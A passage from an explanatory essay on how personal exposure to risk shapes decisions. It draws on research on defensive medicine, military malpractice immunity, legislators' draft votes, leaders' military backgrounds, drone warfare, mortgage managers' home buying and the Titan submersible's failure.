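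The estimate also varies with the patients studied and the method used. Frakes and Gruber report in their appendix that immunity reduced care by about 2% to 4% for urgent conditions, where patients have little time to choose a hospital. When they included children and people over 60, the estimates ranged from 4% to 13%. They call their evidence "suggestive", and it supports the direction of the effect more strongly than the 5% figure.

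Few of the doctors in the study risked their own money. A 1976 law protects military medical staff from personal claims, so a family member who sues over treatment on a base must sue the federal government. Civilian doctors usually have insurance that pays the damages. A lawsuit mainly threatens a doctor's time, reputation and career, and that threat seems to have been enough to change how doctors treated patients.

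Most military doctors also earn a salary, so they make no extra money by ordering another test. Many civilian doctors earn a fee for each service, which gives them a reason to do more besides fear of lawsuits. That fear might affect them more than it affects military doctors, because the fee also encourages extra tests, or less, because they already order so many. NBER lists this among the reasons for caution about applying the 5% figure to the rest of American medicine.

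### When more caution is not better care

If doctors order 22% fewer tests for patients who can't sue, and those patients do no worse, most of the extra tests for patients who can sue are probably a waste. They can also do harm, because CT scans expose patients to radiation and unnecessary procedures carry risks, according to *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands*.

Exposure can also lead doctors to protect themselves by refusing risky work. The same paper describes Chester County in Pennsylvania, where at least two patients died during an hour-long ambulance journey to the next county. A nearer hospital had no neurosurgeon who could treat them, which the paper attributes to the local legal climate. A surgeon who turns down dangerous operations will have fewer deaths and lawsuits, but this doesn't make the population safer, because some patients may die without an operation.

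Doctors report a great deal of defensive medicine. In an American survey, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72% of neurosurgeons who responded said they had ordered scans solely to protect themselves from lawsuits. This is compatible with Frakes and Gruber's modest estimate, because the 72% includes surgeons who rarely order such scans. Neurosurgeons also face an unusually high risk of being sued, and doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to emphasise its drawbacks.

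American states have tried to reduce defensive medicine by making lawsuits harder to win or less lucrative. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, a 2020 paper, describes the results as inconsistent. Some researchers found differences in scanning between states with and without such reforms, while others found no difference in spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The paper cites an estimate that defensive medicine costs the United States $55 billion a year, which is a small share of American health spending. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, by Frakes and Gruber, also describes the effect on national spending as limited.

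A companion study, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020), found a different pattern in childbirth. It applied the same method to births on and off military bases and found that immunity from lawsuits raised the rate of caesarean sections, again with no measurable effect on the health of mothers or babies. This goes against the usual assumption that obstetricians perform caesareans to avoid being sued over a difficult natural birth. A caesarean is major surgery and can go wrong too. An obstetrician with no lawsuit to fear may operate more readily, perhaps because a planned operation is quicker and easier to schedule.

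*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study how changes in liability law affected medical care. Some states reduced the threat to doctors by capping the damages patients could win for pain and suffering, which led to more procedures and more complications. Other states changed a rule that had let patients collect all their damages from whichever defendant had the most money, often the hospital. Doctors then had more reason to worry about their own share of the blame, and both procedures and complications fell. This second reform, which tied each defendant's liability more closely to their own mistakes, provides some of the better evidence that legal exposure can improve medical care.

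Legal exposure therefore seems to push doctors towards the choice they can most easily defend. That means ordering another test for a patient with unexplained chest pain, but in a delivery room it may mean holding off on surgery.

Cheaper care can be worse for patients. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2022), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, compared births in military and civilian hospitals by studying families who moved between bases with and without a hospital. Civilian hospitals used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal immunity, but it is a reason not to assume that every extra dollar spent on a patient is defensive.

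### Whether the immunity still holds

Active-duty patients still can't sue over treatment in a military hospital. The Supreme Court created the rule in *Feres v. United States* (1950), which included two malpractice claims over the work of Army surgeons, and has refused many times to reconsider it. In February 2025 the Court turned away a former reservist left paralysed by surgery at a military hospital (Wilson, 2025, *Supreme Court Won't Revisit Contentious Feres Doctrine*). In November 2025 it declined another case, *Beck v. United States*, about a fatal road accident. Justice Sotomayor (2025) agreed that the rule is hard to justify and produces "deeply unfair results", but left any change to Congress.

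Congress softened the ban on malpractice suits by service members with a law passed in 2019. They can now ask the military for compensation, but they still can't take it to court if it refuses. Nieberg (2026), in *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims*, counted 764 claims by May 2026. The services had approved 73 of them and paid out about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress set aside.

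Many claims fail before anyone rules on the quality of the treatment. The Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) covers 80 claims completed in the year to September 2024. The military services offered a settlement in 12. They rejected 25 on the merits and 27 because the claimant had not fixed a deficient filing, for example by supplying an expert's report. Most of the others were filed too late.

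Military doctors may now face slightly more scrutiny than when Frakes and Gruber's data ended in 2013, but the government still pays malpractice claims and its own lawyers decide them. A bill introduced in June 2026 would let troops sue over sexual misconduct. The bill doesn't cover malpractice, though one legal scholar expects it could lead to further changes (Nieberg, 2026, *Military members assaulted by fellow troops cannot sue the military*).

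### What doctors would choose for themselves

Legal exposure gives doctors a reason to worry about themselves, while bodily exposure would put them in the patient's position. Researchers can at least ask doctors to imagine being the patient. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) presented American primary care doctors with one of two medical dilemmas. They randomly assigned some doctors to imagine being the patient and asked the others what they would recommend to a patient.

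In the first dilemma, 242 doctors considered two operations for colon cancer. Either would cure 80% of patients without complications. With the simpler operation, the other 20% would die within two years. With the alternative, 16% would die and 4% would survive with a complication such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Anyone who would rather live with one of these complications than die should prefer the alternative. Yet 37.8% of doctors chose the simpler operation for themselves, while 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

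The second dilemma, about an imaginary strain of bird flu, had 698 respondents. The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* gives the details. Without treatment, 10% of infected people would die. Treatment would cut deaths from flu to 5%, but would kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyse 4%. For every 100 patients, there would be four fewer deaths and four more cases of paralysis. Treatment would also halve the number who needed a hospital bed. Doctors refused it for themselves 62.9% of the time, but advised a patient to refuse it 48.5% of the time.

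In both cases, imagining the risk to their own bodies made doctors more willing to accept a higher chance of death. This resembles the experiments in which members of the public were more cautious about a friend's health than their own. Some people would prefer a greater risk of death to a risk of paralysis, so the doctors weren't necessarily careless about themselves. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as calling the best choice "debatable". They suggest that doctors who advise someone else are less swayed by emotion, such as dread of a particular complication. If so, a patient who asks "What would you do in my place?" could get worse advice than one who asks for a recommendation.

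Later surveys don't show a consistent gap between the treatment doctors want for themselves and what they advise for patients. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, surgeons recommended an operation to patients slightly more often than they chose one for themselves (44.2% versus 38.5%). In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, slightly more doctors would have accepted an intensive cancer drug with a 1% chance of benefit than would have recommended it (7% versus 3%).

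The gap between what doctors choose for patients and what they would choose for themselves seems larger at the end of life. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli survey about feeding tubes for people with advanced dementia. Many doctors believed that the tubes prevented pneumonia and pressure sores, but more than two thirds wouldn't want one themselves. The paper suggests that social norms, patients' families and workplace habits influence how doctors treat patients, and that doctors feel free of these pressures when deciding for themselves. Doctors who personally bore the consequences of their decisions might therefore treat dying patients less aggressively, which many patients would presumably welcome.

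Doctors' actual experience as patients is better evidence than their responses to imagined illness. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that doctors who gave birth in California were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable women, and had better health outcomes. Other women had more caesareans at hospitals with a financial incentive to perform them, but doctors did not. The obstetrician's own exposure was much the same whether or not the patient was a doctor, but patients with medical training could recognise and question a doubtful recommendation.

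In most other kinds of care, the advantage looks small. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, compared doctors who were patients in the military health system with similar patients who weren't doctors. They measured how often each group received treatments that experts recommend and avoided ones that experts advise against. The doctors did only slightly better, and not on every measure, even though they had medical knowledge and their own health at stake.

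Other evidence on doctors as patients is weaker. Avinger, McClary and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians*, interviewed 21 doctors whose patients included other doctors. Seventeen agreed that these patients could get privileges that others generally couldn't, but none said they changed the treatment plan. They may have changed it without noticing or wanting to admit it. *Are doctors using more preventive medication for cardiovascular disease?* notes that Swedish doctors can prescribe for themselves and may be more likely to have a heart risk diagnosed. Their use of heart drugs is therefore weak evidence of whether they take their own risks more seriously than their patients'.

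### Sewers and drinking water

Unlike doctors, who decide for one patient at a time, governments decide for whole cities. Wealthy officials can often escape the worst of a city's diseases by living in a cleaner part of it, but historians have studied what happened when they couldn't.

London's Great Stink of 1858 is the best-known case. Cholera had killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. Parliament created the Metropolitan Board of Works in 1855 to build new sewers, but the government kept a veto over the Board's plans, and they argued about where the sewage should go and who should pay. In the hot June of 1858 the Thames, full of raw sewage, smelled so bad that staff at the Houses of Parliament, on its bank, hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime. Benjamin Disraeli, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill in mid-July that removed the veto and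 allowed the Board to borrow £3 million. It became law on 2 August.

The timing suggests that a few weeks of stench in Parliament pushed MPs to act when two epidemics had not. MPs had reason to be afraid as well as disgusted, since most educated people then thought foul air caused disease. But this is a single event with nothing to compare it with. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette had already drawn up plans, the newspapers were demanding action, and Parliament might have broken the deadlock within a year or two anyway. MPs also weren't spending much of their own money, because London's ratepayers had to repay the loan.

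The new sewers probably saved many lives. When cholera returned in 1866, most of the deaths were in East London, where the system was unfinished. But the Board released the sewage untreated at Barking and Crossness, well downstream of Parliament, and did not start treating it properly until the late 1880s, despite complaints from people who lived and worked nearby. Decision-makers exposed to a danger have a reason to get rid of it, but sending it to someone else may be cheaper than making it safe.

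In the early twentieth century, many cities in the American South denied Black residents the vote and gave their children inferior schools, yet connected a large share of their homes to water mains and sewers. Werner Troesken, an economic historian, argued in *Water, Race, and Disease* (2004) that white residents had a selfish reason to allow this. Black and white families often lived on or near the same streets, and typhoid could spread from a house without clean water to its neighbours. In more segregated cities, officials could neglect Black neighbourhoods with less danger to white ones, and Troesken found that services there tended to be worse.

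The pattern fits the idea that exposure matters, but the cost of laying pipes could also explain it. Once a city has laid a main under a mixed street, it saves little by leaving out some of the houses, whereas leaving out a whole neighbourhood saves the cost of the main. Troesken's evidence can't fully separate this explanation from fear of infection.

Shaw, Mississippi, illustrates the difficulty. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that 99% of the town's white residents had sewers, compared with just over 80% of its Black residents. Segregation there was almost total, so it was easy to leave Black residents out. Typhoid had also become rare in the United States by then, so white residents had little to fear from their neighbours' lack of sewers.

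### Leaders in the pandemic

COVID-19 threatened politicians personally, older ones much more than younger ones. *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19* (Levin et al., 2020) estimated that the disease killed about 0.4% of infected people aged 55 and 4.6% of those aged 75. If personal risk strongly influenced policy, a 75-year-old leader should have been more cautious than a 55-year-old leader in an otherwise similar place.

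Convincing tests of this seem to be lacking. Older leaders may belong to different parties from younger ones and govern older populations, who need more protection whatever the leader's age. A better study might compare towns where an older candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. But mayors in many countries had little say over the main restrictions.

Leaders who caught Covid-19 don't show a common pattern. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, ordered a lockdown on 23 March 2020, four days before he announced that he had tested positive. He then spent several days in intensive care. That September his scientific advisers recommended a short second lockdown, but he did not announce one until the end of October. His illness may have had more influence on obesity policy. He blamed its severity partly on his weight, and in July his government launched a campaign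 against obesity.

Jair Bolsonaro, the president of Brazil, caught COVID-19 in July 2020 and went on opposing restrictions after he recovered. Donald Trump left hospital that October and told Americans not to be afraid of the virus. At 74 he was at higher risk from it, but he had received an experimental antibody treatment that almost nobody else could get.

Three cases are too few to settle the question, and infection is a poor measure of exposure. A leader who has recovered has some immunity, and so may face less personal danger than before the infection. People who recover may also conclude that the disease is milder than they had thought, particularly if they had excellent care.

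There is better evidence about politicians' exposure to losing their jobs. *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2021) compared countries whose elections happened to fall at different times. Leaders who could run again imposed less strict measures when the next election was closer. The researchers linked this to the possibility that voters might punish leaders for the economic cost of restrictions. Governments near an election may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a change in law. It also doesn't show that the stricter governments chose better, since governments, like doctors, can be too cautious.

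## Are leaders slower to go to war when they or their families may pay for it?

Politicians who send soldiers abroad rarely fight alongside them, but some have children who may have to. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to do the fighting and pay the bills. He thought a king could start one for trivial reasons, since he would not have to give up his banquets or hunts.

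Kant's argument is an early account of moral hazard. It is hard to test because leaders with something to lose from a war usually differ from other leaders in their politics, their age and the countries they govern. American conscription offered an unusually good test because legislators' sons could be drafted but their daughters could not.

### Sons, daughters and the draft

In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) compared members of Congress who had a draft-age son with members who had a daughter of the same age. They traced the children of about 2,300 legislators through census records, obituaries and biographies, and found 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, covering the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam.

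Many of the votes were hard to interpret. For example, an exemption for certain occupations might protect a legislator's son or make the army more likely to call him up in someone else's place. The researchers could classify 140 votes as for or against the draft. Their main estimates use 103 of these, and they separately analysed the other 37, which were on changes to the age limits.

Legislators voted for the draft 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered their support by 7 to 11 percentage points, while having a president from their own party raised it by about 11 points.

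The comparison is persuasive because parents don't choose a child's sex, so legislators with sons and legislators with daughters should have had similar politics and similar voters. McGuirk told Tufts Now it was "like we were doing a clinical trial."

The proposed maximum age ranged from 25 to 45, so a 30-year-old son could be exposed under one bill and safe under another. The researchers could therefore also compare the same legislator's votes at different times, which rules out any explanation based on fixed traits such as a lifelong dislike of war.

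| Comparison | Difference in support for the draft |
|---|---|
| Legislators with a draft-age son, compared with those with a draft-age daughter | 7 to 11 points lower |
| The same legislator while a son was of draft age, allowing for the effect of having a daughter of that age | 6 to 11 points lower |
| Legislators whose only son was just too old, compared with those whose only son was just young enough | About 19 points higher |
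| The same legislator a year after the youngest son became too old, compared with a year before | About 12.5 points higher |

An only daughter's age made no difference at the same limit.

Fathers' support for the draft rose within about a year of their sons becoming too old for it. That estimate is only borderline significant, but the estimate for three years afterwards is almost the same size and more reliable. Self-interest, or at least concern for one's own family, explains this pattern better than a change of principle. A father who feared for his son might have read more about the war and come to oppose the draft on principle, but then he should have gone on opposing it, because other people's sons were still at risk.

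The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Some legislators with daughters had sons-in-law who could be drafted, which would make the gap between the two groups too small. But McGuirk and colleagues counted sons up to four years below the minimum draft age as exposed, which gave the largest estimates of any definition they tried. The comparison at the maximum age avoids both problems but covers only legislators with one son.

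The risk of dying in battle was fairly small. The researchers estimate it at about 0.2% for a man who registered for the draft and 1.2% for one who served. A legislator might also have been able to get a son into the National Guard or a safer post. Many votes changed anyway, which suggests that parents cared about more than the average risk of death. They may have feared injury, or the embarrassment and effort of keeping a son out of the war.

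### A vote on the draft is not a vote on war

A legislator could oppose the draft and still support a war fought by volunteers. Congress also never declared war in Korea or Vietnam, where presidents made the main decisions to fight. The study therefore shows that family exposure changed votes on the draft. Those votes affected the size of the army but did not determine whether the country went to war.

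McGuirk and colleagues also looked at votes unrelated to the draft that divided Congress's best-known "hawks" from its "doves". On these, legislators with draft-age sons voted no differently from those with daughters. This supports the idea that the legislators with sons were protecting them. There was also no sign that exposure made these legislators more peaceful in general, though many of the votes had nothing to do with war.

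The researchers estimate that if every legislator had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes that the draft's supporters won would have gone the other way. The 30 include votes on a 1970 attempt to end the draft and a 1971 attempt to withdraw completely from Southeast Asia. The 1971 vote was much closer to a decision about war itself. The estimate assumes that all legislators would have responded like the ones in the study.

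More exposure would not necessarily have produced better decisions. In August 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House voted 203 to 202 to extend draftees' service. If a few more members had had sons of draft age, the extension might have failed and much of the new army might have been sent home.

Exposure could also lead legislators to act against their voters' wishes. During the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War, when the draft was unpopular, this disadvantage had disappeared. Legislators with draft-age sons had more at stake than most voters, while other legislators had less at stake than the families who would supply the soldiers, so neither group was in quite the right position to weigh the cost to the whole country.

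Some evidence on family ties and war itself comes from Europe's monarchies. McGuirk and colleagues cite research by Benzell and Cooke, who found that kinship between monarchs contributed to a long decline in how often European states fought. A king with a cousin on the enemy's throne had more to lose from a war, but he could also negotiate with that cousin more easily, so exposure may not be the reason. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914, although George V and Wilhelm II were first cousins.

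### What leaders learn from having fought

In the 2004 American presidential election, John Kerry, who had fought in Vietnam, told voters that he would wage war with the lessons he had learned in war. His opponent, George W. Bush, had served in the National Guard without seeing combat. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) tested whether this kind of difference matters. They collected the military records of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and examined how often these leaders started militarised disputes by threatening, displaying or using force against another state.

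Researchers estimated that a leader with no military service had about a 12% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, after adjusting for factors such as a country's power and recent disputes. The chance was 13% for leaders who had seen combat and 18% for those who had served without seeing any. The researchers calculated that service without combat raised the risk by 55%. Leaders with this background were also more likely to start wars.

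Horowitz and Stam suggest that military service makes people more comfortable with using force, but combat teaches them the harm it causes. In an interview with Penn, Horowitz described the most warlike group as having had "the positive socialization of military experience, but without facing the risk of death".

The explanation is plausible, but the result may not apply to most democracies. When the researchers allowed the effect to differ between highly autocratic states and others, nearly all of the extra risk from service without combat appeared in the autocracies. In the other states, the extra risk among leaders who had never been rebels was about 1 percentage point and not statistically significant. The study is therefore of little use in choosing between candidates like Bush and Kerry.

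In autocracies and military regimes, leaders who had seen combat were more likely to start disputes than leaders who had never served. Such regimes may promote officers who like using force, or may do less to restrain their leaders. Former rebels were 58% more likely to start disputes than other leaders, even though rebels often face prison or death if they fail. People who join a rebellion probably mind danger less than most, and those who go on to run a country have taken a risk that succeeded. Similarly, leaders who had fought on the winning side of an earlier war were more likely to start a new one.

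The pattern is even stronger among leaders of militant groups. CREST, a British centre for security research, reports that groups whose leaders had combat experience carried out more than twice as many terrorist attacks a year as statistical models would otherwise predict. Combat may have given these leaders useful skills, and violent groups may also choose experienced fighters as leaders.

Research on American veterans points more towards restraint, at least in starting disputes. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that, from 1816 to 1992, the United States started fewer disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. However, the share of veterans stays high for decades after a major war, and the country may have been reluctant to fight in those decades for other reasons.

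Studies of individual legislators could avoid this problem, but their results are less striking. *Out of the Service, Into the House* cites earlier work that found veteran status had a negligible effect on congressional votes about foreign policy and defence. It argues that researchers should look at narrower questions, where military experience is more likely to matter.

Moral hazard depends on a leader's exposure to the war he is deciding on, not on the danger he faced in the past. A president who came under fire at 20 faces no extra danger from a war he starts at 60. In the model of care, his experience may change his estimate of how likely or how terrible the harm is, but it doesn't change his share of the loss. The draft votes suggest how much this distinction can matter. Legislators whose sons became too old to serve kept whatever they had learned about war, yet their support for the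 draft soon recovered.

A personal stake doesn't always make leaders favour peace, because some fight on when defeat would mean prison or death. Past experience may also influence leaders for longer than a present stake does. A veteran still remembers war after their son is too old to be drafted. But those memories may not favour peace either, since they may be of success, as the former rebels show.

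### Officers who shared the danger

John Beatty, a Union officer in the American Civil War, made enemies when he tried to court-martial men who had left camp without permission. His soldiers signed petitions demanding his resignation. He won their respect at the Battle of Perryville, where he ordered them to lie down but stayed standing himself under heavy fire. Costa (2014), in *Leaders*, uses this story as an example of how officers with little power to punish could still get men to follow them.

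Beatty's gesture kept his men safer and put him in more danger. But an officer who leads from the front usually wants his soldiers to follow. Costa studied 300 Union companies and found that fewer men deserted when their regiment had a higher ratio of officers' to enlisted men's deaths in battle. The desertion rate averaged 11%, and it was 1.4 percentage points lower where that ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held after she allowed for the company's own losses and for signs of commitment to the Union cause, such as the local vote for Lincoln.

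Some officers risked their lives, but Costa found that commissioned officers, on average, did not put themselves in special danger. Sergeants had about 35% higher odds of dying from wounds than the privates they led.

Lower desertion is good for an army, but it doesn't show that officers took better care of soldiers' lives. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) provides better evidence on that, using the records of 2.2 million Union soldiers to study the captains who commanded companies of about 100 men. It rates each captain by how few of his soldiers deserted in weeks without fighting, then looks at what happened in battle.

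Soldiers with above-average captains were 1.6 percentage points less likely to desert on the day of a major battle, compared with an average of 3.9%. But they were also more likely to die. In regiments where the captains' average rating was one standard deviation higher, about 7% more soldiers died in battle. The chance that at least one captain died was also 1.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 15.6%.

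Some of the extra deaths probably occurred because more men stayed to fight. But if only one or two more in every hundred stayed, deaths would rise by only one or two per cent, unless those men faced unusual danger. Better captains may also have started the battle with fuller companies because they had lost fewer men to desertion. The remaining possibility is that their soldiers fought harder and took more risk.

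Ferrara and colleagues digitised 125 battle maps to check whether better captains stayed further from the enemy. Regiments with better captains were neither closer to the enemy nor further away, and deaths from accidents didn't differ either. The researchers conclude that the better captains led by example, at some personal sacrifice.

This effect differs from the one in the model of care. An officer's exposure can persuade others that a risk is worth taking, so the whole group may take more risk. The study doesn't prove that sharing danger caused the extra deaths, because it rated captains by desertions, not by the risks they took. But neither Civil War study gives reason to think soldiers were safer when their officers shared the danger.

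Generals decided whether to attack, and captains had little say. By the First World War, most generals worked well behind the lines, while junior officers led attacks on foot. British officers as a whole died at a higher rate than their men. Critics have often blamed the generals' distance from the trenches for offensives with heavy casualties. A fair test would need similar battles in which the commanding generals faced different amounts of danger. Generals also had a practical reason to stay back, because a general in a forward trench could see one part of the battle but might lose contact with the rest of the army.

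### Weapons without crews

Drones let a government use force without risking a pilot, and many scholars expect this to make leaders readier to fight. Drones reduce a leader's own exposure only indirectly. A president can lose public support when pilots are killed or captured, and using drones avoids that risk.

Some evidence supports the worry that drones make it easier for leaders to go to war. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, cites research, including experiments by Walsh and Schulzke, showing that Americans are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft or troops. Public approval removes one reason for an elected leader to hold back, though it doesn't start a war by itself.

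Leaders may also disagree about which risks drones reduce. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, analysed the language of Presidents Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They found that the two presidents understood the risks of crewed and uncrewed weapons differently. A president who worries mainly about American casualties might see a drone as the cautious choice, while one who worries about the outcome on the ground might prefer troops. The study covers only two presidents in one war and doesn't measure how many strikes either would have ordered without drones.

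A crisis may also be less dangerous when the aircraft shot down is a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Events in between may have contributed to the difference, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the crew.

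He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied state. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

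All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike in retaliation, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. A participant whose team had lost a drone said, "We are not going to war over a Predator", while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off".

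The drone teams still responded. One wanted to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Others suggested a diplomatic protest or a show of force near the border. They worried that Katunia would become bolder if they ignored the attack.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was a crewed plane, even if the plane's pilot was rescued. The difference therefore didn't depend entirely on someone dying.

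The crew seems to matter more than the price of the aircraft. A Predator cost about $4 million and the crewed plane in the game about $17 million, so the teams might have been responding partly to the difference in price. But when Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs, and President Trump emphasised that nobody had been on board. In 1969, by contrast, North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation.

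The war games have limits. Only seven teams took part, and the participants knew that no one would die if they made a bad decision. Katunia could not respond to their plans. The players were also military planners rather than elected politicians, who might feel more pressure to retaliate for a dead crew. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones.

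In another war game, however, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that players were readier to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. So drones may make each incident less dangerous but incidents more frequent. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, his later book calls these incidents "new rungs on the escalation ladder", because states can confront each other over a lost drone without escalating to a wider conflict.

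Whether drones make war more likely overall depends on how many missions are flown and how likely each one is to start a serious clash. Suppose a country flies 10 crewed missions a year near a rival's border, each with a 4% chance of starting a clash, for an average of 0.4 clashes a year. If drones cut the risk to 1% per mission, the country would reach the same average at 40 missions, and flying more than that would make the border more dangerous than before. The war games help to estimate the risk per incident, but not how many more missions a government would order once its own pilots were safe.

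The calculation also leaves out people on the ground. A drone strike may endanger them as much as a strike by a crewed plane, but a government that no longer risks a pilot has one less reason to ask whether the strike is necessary.

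## Why do people who share a danger sometimes ignore it?

Having a lot to lose does not always make people careful. In 2005, two years before house prices began to fall, managers who packaged American mortgages for sale were buying extra homes faster than people in other parts of finance. In 2023 Stockton Rush, whose company took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, died in a submersible that he had designed and was piloting.

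Sharing a danger can fail to make people careful for at least four reasons. People may not realise that they are in danger. Those who agree to face a danger may be the ones who underestimate it. Someone facing ruin may have nothing more to lose by taking another risk. And people who fear punishment may hide near-misses that others would have learned from.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

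Mortgage securitisation means bundling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. After the 2008 crash, many people suspected that the managers who did this had known it was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by studying what these managers did with their own homes. A home is usually a large part of its owner's wealth, so anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to avoid buying more.

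The researchers chose 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. They understood how to price mortgage securities but did not run their companies. The researchers compared the managers with 400 stock analysts, who worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and location. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

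| Yearly average per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Extra homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than either comparison group. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the difference from the analysts was statistically significant but the difference from the lawyers was not. The gap was also wider in Southern California than around New York, even though the bubble was bigger in California and a well-informed buyer should have been more wary there. That regional comparison is shaky because it includes only 52 managers and analysts with homes in Southern California.

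The researchers also calculated the investment return on each person's purchases and sales. From 2000 to 2010, the managers earned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts, after adjusting for age. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, though the sellers are usually the ones accused of having known about the danger. Managers at firms that fared badly in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, did worse than those at firms that came through it well.

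The managers may simply have spent their bonuses on nicer homes. Among buyers, the managers' average income rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But if the managers had expected a crash, they should also have expected their bonuses to stop, yet they became no more cautious about how much they paid relative to their incomes. They also sold many of these homes in 2007 and 2008, apparently in part because they had lost their jobs.

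Home purchases can't show what the managers thought of the loans they were selling. Lawsuits later turned up e-mails in which people in such jobs called mortgage securities garbage. But a manager could know that many poor borrowers would default and still believe that house prices across the country were safe. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares, though such bets were costly and gave imperfect protection.

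*Why Housing?* (2012), a Credit Slips blog post on a rival account of the bubble, puts incentives first, arguing that the firms between borrowers and investors exploited investors' lack of information for short-term gain. Cheng and colleagues accept that both accounts can be true. Pay may also have shaped what the mortgage managers believed, as it may have for the Indian loan officers. If these managers had been required to keep a share of each security, they might have read the loan files more closely. They probably wouldn't have started to doubt house prices, since they were already exposed to those prices through their own homes.

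### The *Titan* submersible

People may also take on a danger because they underrate it. Suppose 100 engineers each estimate the chance that a new kind of submersible will fail on a dive. The true chance is 1 in 50, and their estimates are about right on average, but ten of them put it below 1 in 1,000. If only those ten are willing to dive, every pilot will be badly overconfident. Requiring designers to dive in their own vessels would then drive away the worried ones, who would have been the most careful.

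Rush seems to fit this description. He was chief executive of OceanGate and the main pilot of *Titan*, which had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing him and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes warnings that went back six years:

- In 2017, experts at an industry meeting doubted that a carbon-fibre hull could withstand deep dives. They drafted a letter in March 2018 warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Their society never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft.
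- In January 2018, the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, raised safety problems after inspecting the first hull. Rush told a meeting that Lochridge's view was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take", and the company fired him shortly afterwards.
- The first director of engineering refused to approve the same hull because of damage and worrying sensor readings. His refusal stopped the *Titanic* expedition planned for 2019, and he testified that it also cost him his job.
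- In July 2022, customers heard a loud bang as *Titan*, by then with a second hull, came up from a dive. When a contractor passed on their concerns, a director told her that she lacked an "explorer mindset". The company sent her home early.

OceanGate had tested the second hull on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the *Titanic* at about 3,840 metres. After the 2022 season it left *Titan* outdoors for months in a Newfoundland car park, exposed to freezing and thawing. The storage site had quoted $1,750 for a protective cover, but OceanGate never had one fitted. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a separate investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites a customs declaration that valued the submersible and its launch equipment at about $4.2 million.

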